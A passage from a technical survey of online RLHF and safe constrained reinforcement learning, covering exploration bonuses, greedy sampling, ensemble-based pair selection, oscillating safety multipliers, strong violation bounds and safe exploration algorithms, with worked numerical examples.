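The reported margins of error are about 0.6 points in the first two columns. The preference model that labelled the training data was also the judge on the held-out prompts. DEPO's comparisons were spread more evenly over the feature space than those of the other methods, which is what its bonus is designed to achieve. All four methods scored lower in the second round on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. In the third round XPO's score fell slightly further, while the other three partly recovered. Zhang and colleagues suggest that exploration can cause such temporary losses, but DPO, which has no exploration bonus, lost the most.

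### Why greedy sampling can also work

Some recent results seem to make all these bonuses unnecessary. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that samples one response in each pair from the best policy for its current estimates, without optimism, and the other from the reference policy. Its regret grows only like log K. In the paper's simulations, it performed about as well as methods with optimistic or pessimistic estimates.

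The KL penalty makes this fast rate possible. As in the offline analysis, an error of ε in the reward causes a loss of only about ε²/(2β). If the error after k comparisons is about 1/√k, the loss is proportional to 1/k, and the sum of 1/k over 10,000 rounds is about 10. If the loss were proportional to ε instead of ε², the corresponding sum, of 1/√k, would be about 200.

The KL penalty also guarantees some exploration. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy's probability for a response is at most exp(1/β) times the reference policy's, so any response that the best policy often gives must eventually appear in the reference policy's samples. But this can take a very long time, and the regret bound of Wu and colleagues contains the factor exp(1/β).

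| KL weight β | Rounds for which passive exploration can fail, ½·exp(1/(8β)) | Factor in the greedy bound, exp(1/β) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6 | 5 × 10⁸ |
| 0.02 | 260 | 5 × 10²¹ |
| 0.01 | 134,000 | 3 × 10⁴³ |

The two results are therefore compatible. Xie and colleagues prove that relying on the reference policy can take exponentially many rounds when β is small, and Wu and colleagues prove that regret is logarithmic up to a factor exponential in 1/β. With β = 0.05, the greedy bound is larger than K until K exceeds 10 billion, even if every other factor is 1. With β = 1, the exponential factor is only 2.7, and greedy sampling needs no additional exploration.

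Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, obtain a greedy bound without the exponential factor. They allow cyclic preferences and model the chance that y beats y′ as

σ(φ(y)ᵀ Θ φ(y′)),

where Θ is an unknown matrix that changes sign when transposed, so that swapping the two responses swaps their winning probabilities. Regret measures how badly the learner's policy can lose to the strongest opponent, with the penalty included. They prove that this loss is at most proportional to the squared error in Θ for any strongly convex penalty, a class that includes KL and many alternatives. The fast rate therefore doesn't depend on the special formula for the best policy under KL.

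Their regret bound is the smaller of

d⁴ · (log K)² / (β · C_min) and d² · √(K / C_min),

apart from constants and smaller logarithms. The number C_min comes from an assumption about coverage, namely that the responses vary enough in their features. This assumption takes the place of deliberate exploration. In the example of Xie and colleagues, the difficulty is precisely that the pairs drawn contain almost no variation, with A appearing in only one pair in 11,000. The bound is also too weak to be useful for a language model. With 512 features, the second expression is larger than K until K reaches about 69 billion, even if C_min is 1.

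Greedy sampling is a reasonable choice when the reference policy already gives good responses fairly often or β is large, but a poor one when good responses are very rare. A limit on harm may weaken the case for it further, because the KL penalty doesn't square errors in the cost.

### Asking about the most disputed pair

The largest measured saving comes from a method that chooses among responses the model has already written. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model at Google DeepMind. For each prompt, the current policy writes 16 responses, and the method collects a judgement only on the pair about which its reward estimates disagree most.

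Asghari and colleagues measure disagreement with an ensemble of 100 small networks attached to the reward model. The ensemble adds less than 5% to the model's parameters. Each network has a different random starting point and estimates the probability that one response will beat the other. The method selects the pair whose 100 probabilities have the largest variance.

| Estimates within the ensemble | Variance | Value of asking |
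|---|---|---|
| Half give 90%, half give 10% | 0.16 | High, because the answer shows which half is closer |
| All give 50% | 0 | None, because the ensemble already agrees that the choice is a coin toss |
| Half estimate a reward gap of 5, half a gap of 8 | 0.00001 | Very low, because both gaps make the winner almost certain |

The last row shows an advantage over measuring uncertainty in the reward itself. In that row, the networks disagree strongly about the gap, but a single comparison would reveal almost nothing about it. In one example from Asghari and colleagues, the prompt asked whether a remark about drinking water was positive or negative. The least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

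The reward model and the policy are updated after every 64 comparisons. Earlier online methods of this kind improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive number, which they call an "affirmative nudge", to each training signal.

With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the full method matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000. The often-quoted 1,000-fold reduction in data is a projection from fitted curves to a million comparisons, which nobody has collected. The choice of pairs explains only part of the measured reduction, since the offline method also lacked the frequent updates and the nudge. A larger model trained on real human choices simulated all the feedback and scored the final policies. People may be less consistent than this model, and their preferences may not follow the Bradley–Terry formula that it uses.

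The method also can't select a response that the policy never generates. In the example where A appears once in 22,000 responses, a set of 16 contains A for about one prompt in 1,400. That is eight times as often as with a set of two, but A still appears only by chance. Asghari and colleagues also restrict the policy to the five most likely tokens (short pieces of text) at each step, so it can't generate a response that requires any other token.

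### Uncertain because harmful

All these methods treat a lack of data as a reason to try a response. But the reference policy may rarely give a response because it was previously trained not to. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests seldom writes detailed instructions for carrying them out, so its training data contain few comparisons that involve such instructions, and their estimated reward is uncertain. The instructions may also be very helpful to the person who asked.

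Suppose that this is why response A appears only once in 22,000 responses, and that A has a cost of 5 while B has a cost of −0.3. Passive exploration hardly ever finds A, so the average cost stays close to −0.3 for thousands of rounds. XPO gives A almost every time from the second round, so the current policy's average cost jumps to nearly 5. Helpfulness comparisons won't correct this, because A is the more helpful response. Selecting the most disputed pair carries a similar risk. If one of the 16 responses complies with a dangerous request and the others refuse, the ensemble may well disagree most about the one that complies.

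Avoiding every response that is rare under the reference policy would be safe, but the learner would never find the harmless ones. To tell these from the harmful ones, it needs estimates of safety cost, with their own measure of uncertainty and possibly their own exploration bonus. None of the methods above has such estimates, because their objectives include only reward.

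## Adjusting the safety multiplier during training

With a fixed dataset, a solver can find the multiplier λ from the fitted scores before anyone trains the policy. Online, the scores and the policy change in every round, so the learner has to adjust λ as it goes. It raises λ when the measured cost is above the limit of 0 and lowers it otherwise:

λ_{k+1} = clip(λ_k + η · ĉ_k).

Here ĉ_k is the measured average cost of the policy in round k, η is the step size, and "clip" moves any value outside a permitted range to the nearest end of that range.

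The Slater condition determines Λ, the top of the range for λ. In the two-response example, it implies that the correct multiplier λ* is at most 1.06, and Wei and colleagues would set Λ to twice that figure. The extra room is needed to control the violation. If a policy exceeds the limit by v, its reward can beat the best permitted reward by at most λ*v. Convergence proofs show that the lost reward plus Λv is at most some small δ. Together, these bounds give (Λ − λ*)v ≤ δ. If Λ is at least 2λ*, then v is at most 2δ/Λ, but if Λ equals λ*, the inequality puts no limit on v.

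Wei and colleagues also keep λ above a small positive minimum, because their loss divides by λ. They found that performance barely depended on the maximum allowed value of λ. The step size used to update λ matters more. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a multiplier that reacts too slowly lets the policy break the limit, and one that reacts too strongly makes the policy overcautious.

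### Old labels or fresh ones

To estimate the current policy's average cost, PD-DPO reweights old labels by π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), while O-PD-DPO collects fresh ones. Wei and colleagues prove an error bound for PD-DPO that includes the largest of these ratios as a factor. The table shows how reweighting affects the standard error when the current policy gives A 30% of the time and the learner has 1,000 old responses with perfectly accurate labels. With 1,000 fresh responses instead, the standard error would be 0.014 in every row.

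| Probability of A under the reference policy | Standard error with 1,000 old responses | Old responses needed to match 1,000 fresh ones |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.014 | 1,000 |
| 5% | 0.030 | 4,400 |
| 1% | 0.067 | 21,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.21 | 210,000 |

PD-DPO also uses the same labelled sample in every round, so the sample's errors don't average out. Suppose the reference policy gives A 1% of the time and the sample contains 7 copies of A instead of the expected 10. The learner then settles on giving A 38% of the time, with a true average cost of 0.08, and further rounds won't correct this. Fresh samples have independent errors, which partly cancel over many rounds. The bound for O-PD-DPO doesn't contain the ratio.

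Fresh labels cost more than old ones because annotators have to supply them in every round. In a language-model experiment, Wei and colleagues used only 1,024 old labels to adjust the safety multiplier λ. They started from a policy trained with λ fixed at 2 and improved on the fixed-multiplier results with less than an hour of further training.

### How the multiplier overshoots

Even with perfect measurements, λ may not settle. In the two-response example, the correct multiplier is 1. The policy gives A 76% of the time when λ is 0.9, but only 5% when it is 1.1. If the learner computes the best policy for each λ, measures its cost exactly and uses a step size of 0.6, it ends up alternating between two policies. With λ at 0.95, the policy gives A 54% of the time, and the excess cost of 0.24 raises λ to 1.09. The next policy gives A only 6% of the time, which brings λ back to 0.95. A step size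 below about 0.48 would let λ settle. Raising β from 0.05 to 0.5 would raise that limit to about 4.8.

In practice the policy takes only a few training steps between changes in λ, so it lags behind those changes. Li and colleagues ran this version of the example with a step size of 0.6 for both the policy and the multiplier, and the standard method never converged. The table shows such a run, which starts from the reference policy with λ = 0 and updates the policy and λ using the previous round's values.

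| Round | λ | Share of A | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30% | 0.00 |
| 6 | 1.1 | 83% | +0.53 |
| 11 | 2.3 | 32% | +0.02 |
| 20 | 1.1 | 0.7% | −0.29 |
| 27 | 0 | 7% | −0.23 |
| 30 | 0 | 34% | +0.04 |

The multiplier keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, even after the share of A starts to fall. By round 11 the cost is almost back at the limit, but λ is more than twice its correct value, so the policy keeps moving away from A. The same thing then happens in reverse, and by round 30 the cycle is starting again.

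Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simpler game, in which one player picks x to maximise xy and the other picks y to minimise it. The solution is x = y = 0. Each pair of simultaneous steps of size η moves at right angles to the solution, so the distance from it grows by a factor of √(1 + η²). In RLHF, the KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the solution, but nothing similar pulls λ, because the Lagrangian is linear in λ. In the two-response example, the KL penalty is strong enough to offset the growth only if both step sizes are below about 0.24. Even with the best step sizes, a small error takes about 465 rounds to halve.

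### Why many theorems cover only an average

The average over all rounds behaves much better than any single policy. The multiplier is in effect a running total of the measured costs. As long as it never reaches the top of its range,

Σ_k ĉ_k ≤ (λ_{K+1} − λ_1)/η.

If λ starts at 0 and ends near 1, and the step size is 0.1, the costs add up to at most about 10. Over 1,000 rounds the average cost is therefore at most 0.01, however much the cost varies between individual policies. This guarantee applies to a mixture that picks one of the K policies at random for each prompt.

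To use the mixture, a developer would have to store every policy. Pandit and colleagues object that developers can't average the parameters of a large model instead. Averaging would also produce a different policy. For example, an equal mixture of the two policies that give A 54% and 6% of the time gives A 30% of the time, but a policy with the average of their log-odds gives A 22% of the time.

Pandit and colleagues keep λ fixed and add a penalty of λ · max(average cost, 0), which applies only above the limit. In the example, any fixed λ above 1 makes 30% the best share of A, because more of A adds reward without a penalty up to 30% and adds more penalty than reward beyond it. But the penalty switches on abruptly at the limit, where a small error in the measured cost can turn it on or off by mistake.

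### Counting violations that cannot cancel

An average can hide rounds in which people read many harmful responses. Write c(π_k) for the true average cost of the policy in round k. Theorems use two different totals:

violation with cancellation = Σ_k c(π_k),

strong violation = Σ_k max(c(π_k), 0).

The table compares them over 1,000 rounds of the two-response example.

| Policies used | Violation with cancellation | Strong violation |
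|---|---|---|
| A 30% of the time in every round | 0 | 0 |
| A 31% of the time in every round | 10 | 10 |
| A 54% and 6% of the time in alternate rounds | 0 | 118 |
| The 30-round cycle above | −20 | 129 |

The last two learners look safer than the one that gives A 31% of the time when violation is measured with cancellation, but their strong violation is more than ten times as large. Strong regret likewise counts lost reward without cancellation, so extra reward earned by breaking the limit in one round can't offset reward lost in another.

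*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) gives the first proof that a method that updates the policy and the multiplier together can keep strong violation growing more slowly than K. The proof covers constrained Markov decision processes (constrained MDPs) with finitely many states and actions, in which an agent takes a series of actions under a limit on average cost. The agent sees numerical rewards and costs instead of human comparisons.

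Their method adds an entropy bonus, which keeps the policy random, and a term that pulls λ towards 0:

λ_{k+1} = clip((1 − ητ)λ_k + η · ĉ_k),

where τ sets the strength of the pull. This damps the oscillation, but it also moves the resting point, because λ now stops changing when the average cost equals τλ instead of 0. In the two-response example, τ = 0.05 would leave the policy giving A 35% of the time. The theory therefore uses a smaller τ when the number of rounds is larger.

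The resulting bound on strong violation grows like K^0.93. It implies that the share of rounds with a violation above any fixed size goes to zero, but slowly. Under this bound, dividing the average violation by 10 would take about 10^14 times as many rounds.

In simulations with five states and five actions, the undamped method kept breaking the limit for as long as it ran. A larger step size made it oscillate faster, but changing the step size didn't reduce the swings. The damped method settled on a safe policy. Müller and colleagues tuned its settings by hand because the theorem's settings would have needed many more rounds to show a benefit.

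### Safety margins that shrink over time

*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) combines this damping with a safety margin. In round k, its algorithm, FlexDOME, requires an average cost of at most −m_k instead of 0. Both the margin m_k and the damping τ shrink like k^(−1/6). The table shows the two-response example with a margin of 0.2 · k^(−1/6).

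| Round | Margin | Largest share of A allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.10 | 20% |
| 4,096 | 0.05 | 25% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 28% |

Earlier methods with margins only made the total margin large enough to offset the total violation, which works if violations can cancel. Zuo and colleagues instead compare the margin with the error in each round. Their analysis bounds the violation in round k by

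max(e_k + b·τ_k − m_k, 0),

where e_k combines the errors from estimation and from unfinished training, and b is a constant, so b·τ_k covers the shift that damping causes. The slowest of these errors shrinks like k^(−1/6), apart from logarithms. A large enough margin that shrinks at the same rate therefore covers all of them after some initial period, and later rounds add no violation. A margin that shrank faster would eventually be too small.

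Strong violation then stays constant apart from logarithmic factors, but strong regret is of order K^(5/6) because the margin gives up some reward in every round. Dividing the average regret per round by 10 takes a million times as many rounds. Other methods achieve strong regret of order √K, but their strong violation also grows like √K and they have no guarantee for the last policy. Zuo and colleagues prove that, with suitable settings, the last policy after about ε^(−4) · log(1/ε) rounds (ignoring constants) is within about ε of the best permitted reward and doesn't break the limit at all.

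The constant in the violation bound may be very large because the proof allows for the greatest possible violation in every round of the initial period. In experiments with 20 states and five actions, FlexDOME kept violations near zero and lost slightly more reward than an earlier damped method. Without damping, the oscillations returned. However, Zuo and colleagues multiplied the theoretical margin by 0.00001 because it was too cautious, so these experiments hardly test the theorem's margin.

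FlexDOME also relies on numerical feedback. With human comparisons instead, the margin would also have to cover errors in the fitted scores.

### Predicting the next update

The optimistic primal-dual method of Li and colleagues tackles the oscillation directly. "Primal" refers to the policy and "dual" to the multiplier. The method keeps a main version of each and a predicted version of each. Every round has four steps:

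1. Predict the next policy by updating the main policy with the previous round's predicted multiplier.
2. Predict the next multiplier by updating the main multiplier with the cost of the previous round's predicted policy.
3. Update the main policy again from its original position, this time with the new predicted multiplier.
4. Update the main multiplier with the cost of the new predicted policy.

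Each main update therefore responds to the other variable's predicted next value. "Optimistic" here means assuming that the next gradient will resemble the last one, not exploring responses whose scores might be high. The reward and cost models stay fixed, and the method uses no new human judgements.

For language models, Li and colleagues use a simpler correction to the multiplier. They replace the latest cost ĉ_k in the standard update with 2ĉ_k − ĉ_{k−1}. If the cost has fallen from 0.5 to 0.3, the update uses 0.1, so the multiplier grows more slowly before the cost reaches the limit. Over many rounds, the extra terms ĉ_k − ĉ_{k−1} add up to roughly the latest cost. The accumulated adjustment therefore depends on both the latest cost and the sum of past costs, which control engineers call proportional and integral control. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a related 2020 method by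 Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel that adds proportional and derivative terms to the multiplier update to reduce overshoot.

In the two-response example, the full method converged with step sizes of 0.6, which made the standard method fail. The table shows how a small error near the solution changes under several versions of the update.

| Update | Step sizes | Small error near the solution |
|---|---|---|
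| Standard | 0.6 | Grows by about 2% a round |
| Standard, with the best step sizes | 0.12 | Halves in about 465 rounds |
| Standard, but with the cost measured after the policy update | 0.6 | Halves in about 46 rounds |
| Correction to the multiplier only | 0.6 | Halves in about 54 rounds |
| Full optimistic method | 0.6 | Halves in about 12 rounds |

Whether the standard method fails thus depends on the step size and the order of the updates. The optimistic method is much faster in this example, but it isn't the only way to converge.

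Li and colleagues prove that the distance of the last policy and multiplier from the solution shrinks by at least a fixed factor each round. The distance is the KL divergence of the best permitted policy from the current one plus the squared error in λ. The proof assumes the Slater condition, bounded scores and a reference policy that gives every response at least some minimum probability. It also assumes that the learner can choose any distribution over responses and compute each update exactly. For neural networks, they prove convergence only to a neighbourhood of the solution. The size of this neighbourhood depends on the error in each update and on the minimum probability, which is extremely small for long responses.

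Li and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model, using the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. They updated the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and applied the correction only to the multiplier. They chose large step sizes to make the standard method unstable. Their method met the limit and scored better on both helpfulness and safety, as measured by the same reward and cost models used in training. This suggests that the correction makes training less sensitive to a poor choice of step size, but it doesn't show an advantage over a well-tuned standard method.

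### Learning from fresh comparisons without a reward model

Liu and colleagues replace the fixed scores with new human judgements in every round. They treat a conversation as a process with no fixed end, in which each step counts for less than the one before (10% less with a discount factor of 0.9, for example). A state is the conversation so far, and an action is what the model does next. Annotators compare conversations for helpfulness and for harm, and they also give yes-or-no judgements of harm, which the learner uses to update λ. M people answer each question, and the learner converts the share of votes into a difference in scores, without fitting a reward or cost model.

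The first of their two methods, NPGPD-HF, estimates the value of every action in every state. It starts one conversation with the action in question and another from the same state with an action from the current policy, and M annotators compare them. The policy then gives more probability to actions that make conversations more helpful, after subtracting λ times the extra harm. After K rounds, both the average lost reward and the violation of the average cost are of order

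1/√K + (1/γ) · √(log M / M) + the error from cutting conversations short,

where γ is the minimum slope of the link function. In the experiment described below, the last term is only about 0.002, because the conversations run to 80 steps.

The number of judgements is a bigger problem. With ten states, four actions and M = 64, a round takes at least 5,184 judgements. Reducing the voting error to order 1/√K requires M to grow like K log K. An error of about 0.01 would therefore take 10,000 rounds with about 92,000 people answering each of 81 questions, or 75 billion judgements before counting constants. The method needs so many judgements partly because it uses each vote only once, whereas a fitted reward model can use the votes from all earlier rounds.

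ZPGPD-HF, the other method, needs far fewer judgements per round. It changes the policy's parameters slightly in a random direction and has annotators compare a conversation from the changed policy with one from the current policy. If they prefer the changed policy, after allowing for harm, the learner moves in that direction. With M = 64, a round can take as few as 192 judgements, however many states there are. But each round reveals only whether one direction is better, so progress is slower. The optimisation error is of order d/K^(1/4), where d is the number of state-action pairs and K is the number of rounds. With d = 40, reducing the error to 0.1 would take about 26 billion rounds, even ignoring constants.

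The voting error also shrinks more slowly, like (log M / M)^(1/4) for the violation. The theorem gives a square root for the lost reward, but the proof bounds the gradient error only with a fourth root, so the slower rate probably applies to both.

The violation guarantees for both methods concern the average over rounds, so unsafe rounds can cancel against safe ones.

Neither method explores deliberately. NPGPD-HF doesn't need to, because it assumes a simulator that can start a conversation from any state with any action. That is possible when the states fit in a small table, but nobody can list every conversation a language model might have. ZPGPD-HF only needs to draw starting states from a fixed distribution, but that distribution must cover every state the best policy visits. Its full error bound contains the square of the largest ratio between how often the best policy visits a state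 and how often conversations start there. If the best policy spends 10% of its time in a state where only one conversation in 10,000 starts, the ratio is at least 1,000 and its square is at least a million.

Liu and colleagues tested both methods on a random problem with ten states and four actions, using simulated annotators. NPGPD-HF improved quickly and did about as well with 64 annotators per question as with 256. ZPGPD-HF was much slower, and with 16 annotators it ended with a considerably larger loss of reward. Every state was equally likely to be the starting point, so the experiment didn't test starting distributions that miss important states.

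## Keeping the data collection itself safe

Harmful responses matter less during training if only paid annotators read them, because the developer can warn the annotators, limit their exposure and delete the responses afterwards. A chat service that asks its users to choose between two responses lacks these protections, and making the policy safer later doesn't help a user who has already read a harmful response.

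O-PD-DPO, the online algorithm of Wei and colleagues, is optimistic about cost as well as reward, so it tries responses that might be harmless. Only the mixture of all its policies has to meet the safety limit. That may be acceptable with paid annotators, but live users need a guarantee for every round. Even a bound of order √K on strong violation isn't enough, because over K = 10,000 rounds it allows a learner to exceed the limit by 1 unit in 100 separate rounds.

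Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026) add a commercial reason for care in *Conservative Dueling Bandits*: people who repeatedly see two unhelpful answers have little reason to keep trusting the system. They also note that a new system usually replaces one that people already find acceptable, so the developer often has a trusted policy to start from.

### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

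The usual method starts from a policy that the developer knows to be safe, with an average cost of −ξ. In each round, the learner considers only policies that would meet the limit even under the highest costs consistent with the data. Among these, it picks the one with the highest reward under the most favourable rewards consistent with the data.

In the two-response example, "always B" can serve as the known safe policy, with ξ = 0.3. Suppose the learner knows B's cost exactly and estimates A's cost correctly at 0.7, but with a margin of error e. It has to allow for A's cost being as high as 0.7 + e, so it can give A with probability at most 0.3/(1 + e).

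| Margin of error for A's cost | Largest share of A | True average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | −0.20 |
| 1 | 15% | −0.15 |
| 0.5 | 20% | −0.10 |
| 0.1 | 27% | −0.03 |
| 0 | 30% | 0.00 |

Even when A's cost could be as high as 2.7, the learner can try A one time in ten. Those trials shrink the margin of error, which allows the learner to try A more often. An offline learner that tightens its limit can't shrink its margin this way, because its dataset is fixed.

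This process is slower when there is less slack. If B's cost were −0.03 instead of −0.3, A could be used only 1.1% of the time at a margin of error of 2, and the same number of trials of A would take about nine times as many rounds.

Pessimism about cost also complicates the proof that the learner does well. Optimism normally works because the best policy is always among the options and never looks worse than it is. Here the best permitted policy π* usually fails the pessimistic test at first. Suppose that the pessimistic estimate of its cost is too high by up to 2e, and that the learner knows the cost of the safe policy well. A mixture that follows π* with probability w and the safe policy otherwise passes the test if

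2e · w − ξ · (1 − w) ≤ 0, or w ≤ ξ/(ξ + 2e).

At the largest such w, the mixture's reward falls short of π*'s by at most 2e/ξ times the difference in reward between the two policies. The learner therefore increases its exploration bonus on reward by an amount of this size, so that the mixture's estimated reward, including the bonus, is at least the true reward of π*. This larger bonus is why regret bounds for safe learning contain a factor of 1/ξ.

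### A guarantee for every episode

*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) applies the recipe to an agent that takes H actions in each of K episodes. It starts with H = 1, where the agent receives noisy numerical measurements of reward and safety after each action. In the multi-step version, the agent knows the reward and safety functions but has to learn how its actions change the state. The paper assumes that rewards, costs and transitions are all linear in d known features.

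Each episode has four steps:

1. Compute optimistic estimates of future reward and pessimistic estimates of future safety from the data so far.
2. Build a family of policies, one for each multiplier λ, that choose actions with probability proportional to the exponential of estimated reward plus λ times estimated safety. This is the same form as π_λ, with a bonus for randomness in place of the KL penalty.
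3. Test the largest λ allowed. If even that policy fails the pessimistic limit, run the known safe policy. Otherwise, use λ = 0 if it passes, or repeatedly halve the interval between a failing and a passing λ and take the passing end.
4. Run the chosen policy for one episode and record what happens.

The algorithm sometimes runs the known safe policy because its estimates may be too poor to confirm that even this policy is safe. Each such run gives it more data about the states that the policy visits. Kitamura and colleagues prove that the number of episodes in which the algorithm is still too uncertain about the safe policy grows only like log K. With high probability, every policy it runs meets the limit on average cost, and the regret is at most of order

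H²√(d³K) + d³H⁴/ξ² + (H⁴/ξ)·√(d⁵K),

apart from logarithms. Halving ξ doubles the last term and quadruples the middle one. A dependence on 1/ξ² is unavoidable, according to an earlier lower bound that they cite. Nobody had shown whether the factor 1/ξ on √K is necessary too, although every earlier safe method they review also has it.

The bound describes how fast regret grows. With ten features, ten steps and ξ = 0.3, its last term exceeds the largest possible regret until K passes a trillion. In simulations, Kitamura and colleagues found no violations of the limit, and regret grew more slowly than K. An earlier algorithm for the same kind of problem did violate the limit.

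The method handles only one safety limit. A developer with separate limits for harms such as dangerous instructions and abusive language would need two multipliers, but the search in step 3 relies on the policy getting safer as a single multiplier, λ, rises. The proof also assumes that every episode starts from the same state, so it doesn't cover prompts chosen by an adversary.

### Starting without a safe policy

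*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) had already combined optimism about reward with pessimism about cost, for problems with small tables of states and actions. When the learner knows a strictly safe policy and its cost, the paper's algorithm has no violations with high probability and regret of order √K. It chooses each policy by solving a linear program that grows with the number of states, which is impractical for large problems.

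A learner may know that a strictly safe policy exists, and how far its cost falls below the limit, but not which policy it is. In that case, no algorithm can be guaranteed to be safe in the first episode. One algorithm for this setting updates a Lagrange multiplier, estimates costs optimistically and adds a safety margin that shrinks roughly as 1/√k, where k is the episode number. Its total constraint violation stays below a constant regardless of the number of episodes.

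With ten states, four actions, ten steps and ξ = 1, that constant is more than 40 million even without the logarithms. The total also allows cancellation between episodes.

A limit on each episode has a similar weakness within the episode. In a conversation of ten turns, one turn can exceed the limit by 0.5 if each of the other nine is 0.1 below it. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) applies the limit to every step and adds up the excesses without letting steps below the limit offset them. For single responses, this is the stronger condition that c(x, y) ≤ 0 for every response, which rules out A completely in the two-response example.

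The SVAE algorithm needs no known safe policy. It keeps every action that could still be safe and drops an action once it has enough evidence that the action's cost is too high or that the action can lead to a state with no safe action left. It explores optimistically among the remaining actions. It therefore takes unsafe actions until it has gathered that evidence, so it can limit harm but not prevent it.

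The regret bound depends on how hard it is to recognise the unsafe actions. An action whose cost exceeds the limit by g contributes 1/g² to this difficulty, so an excess of 0.1 contributes 100 and an excess of 0.01 contributes 10,000. If an action is itself within the limit but leads once in 1,000 times to a dead end with a difficulty of 100, it contributes 100,000. With D for the sum over all unsafe actions that the agent could meet while behaving safely, the regret is at most of order

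√(|S||A|H · min(V, K·v)) + |S|·√(|A|H³ · min(K, D)) + |S|²|A|H².

Here v is the largest variance of total reward under any safe policy, and V is the variance the learner encounters before its first unsafe action in each episode. The safety constraint can thus make the reward easier to learn by removing actions with unpredictable results. If v is 0, regret on a fixed problem grows only logarithmically. But Zuo, Stradi and colleagues prove that neither kind of difficulty can be avoided in general. Even with perfectly predictable rewards, some problems force regret of order √(|S||A|H · min(K, D)) while the learner finds out what is safe.

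The table compares the guarantees, without constants and logarithms.

| Method | Starting knowledge | Violation during learning | How regret grows with K and ξ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitamura and colleagues | A safe policy and its slack | None in any episode | √K/ξ + 1/ξ² |
| Liu, Zhou and colleagues, zero violation | A safe policy and its cost | None in any episode | √K/ξ + 1/ξ² for ξ below 1 |
| Liu, Zhou and colleagues, bounded violation | Only the slack of some safe policy | Constant total, with cancellation | √K/ξ + 1/ξ² |
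| Zuo, Stradi and colleagues | Only that some safe policy exists | Total of order √K, without cancellation | √K at worst |

If every unsafe action in SVAE's problem exceeds the limit by at least some fixed amount, its total violation grows only logarithmically with K.

### When safe learning is impossible

Starting with known safe actions doesn't guarantee that a learner can find more. Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, study a learner that begins with a set of safe actions and must choose a safe action in every round. It can add an action to the set only if that action is safe under every cost function consistent with its data.

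The learner can get stuck within its safe set. Suppose it knows the cost of every action in the set but cannot infer from these costs whether any given action outside it is safe. It would then learn nothing new about safety from more trials within the set, and it is not allowed to try anything else. If the best safe action lies outside the set and is better by g than the best action inside, any algorithm that guarantees safety in every round has regret of at least gK over K rounds.

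In their simplest example, costs are linear in an action's features, and the only known safe action has all its features equal to zero. Taking that action reveals nothing about the weights, so the learner has to keep taking it forever. The problem would be easy if only the total violation had to be small, and Sridharan and Yoo give an algorithm for this case whose regret and total violation both grow more slowly than K. The impossibility therefore comes from requiring safety in every round, not from difficulty in estimating the costs.

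The same thing can happen with language-model responses. Response C, introduced earlier, has a feature that no other response shares and a cost of either −0.5 or 5. If each response must meet the limit, a learner that knows only B to be safe can never try C. If the limit applies to the policy's average cost, B's slack lets the learner try C occasionally. Giving C 5.6% of the time keeps the average cost below 0 even if C's cost is 5. The results of Kitamura and colleagues rely on this kind of slack, which disappears when ξ is 0.

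Sridharan and Yoo also give conditions under which the safe set grows. For linear costs, if every action whose feature vector has length at most b is safe, their algorithm has regret of order d√K/b, so a smaller initial safe set again means more regret. The learner can receive yes-or-no safety answers, similar to the harm labels used in RLHF, instead of numerical costs. However, after each round it sees how well every action would have done, so it never has to explore to learn about reward.

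### A constraint that comparisons can check

Deb and colleagues remove the need for numerical feedback. They study a dueling bandit, in which the learner shows a user two items in each round and sees only which one the user prefers. For a language model, the items are candidate responses to a prompt, and one of them comes from a trusted baseline policy. The learner's choices don't affect later prompts.

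The score of a response is its probability of beating the best response available for that prompt:

score(y) = σ(r(y) − r(y*)),

where y* is the best response. The best possible score is one half. After every round k, the responses shown so far must satisfy

Σ_{i≤k} max(score(y_i), score(y′_i)) ≥ (1 − α) · Σ_{i≤k} score(baseline_i).

With α = 5%, the better response in each pair must keep at least 95% of the baseline's total score. A constant b(x) added to every reward for a prompt cancels, so the rewards don't need a fixed zero point for this requirement.

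The constraint lets the learner build up a margin in some rounds and use it in others. Suppose the baseline's reward is 0.5 below the best, which gives it a score of 0.38. Each round that shows the baseline adds 5% of this score, or 0.019, to the margin. A pair in which both responses fall 2 short of the best scores only 0.12 and reduces the margin by 0.24, so the learner needs 13 baseline rounds to offset it. A pair that contains the best response adds 0.14.

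"Safe at all times" here means that the running total never violates the constraint, so individual rounds can still be poor. After 1,000 rounds that included the best response, the constraint would allow about 590 consecutive poor pairs. This is weaker than the guarantee of Kitamura and colleagues, which applies to each episode.

### Why an existing safety test fails

CLUCB, a method for numerical rewards that Kazerouni and colleagues published in 2017, calculates the lowest total reward that its exploratory choices could have earned, adds the known reward of its baseline rounds, and explores only if the total is high enough. Deb and colleagues show what can happen when the same test uses confidence sets built from comparisons.

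In their example, every prompt has two responses, each with a reward of 0.5 plus a variable part, which lies between 0 and 0.24 when α = 5%. The baseline always gives the worse response, so the learner cannot make an unsafe choice. But comparisons reveal only the difference between the variable parts, so the confidence set always contains a reward function in which the shared 0.5 is 0 instead.

Under that function, a pair contributes at most 0.24, while the test requires at least 0.475 per round. The learner can pass only by building up credit with baseline rounds, which must always make up at least 47.5% of the total. With high probability, the regret over a long run is at least 0.0017 per round, so total regret grows in proportion to K.

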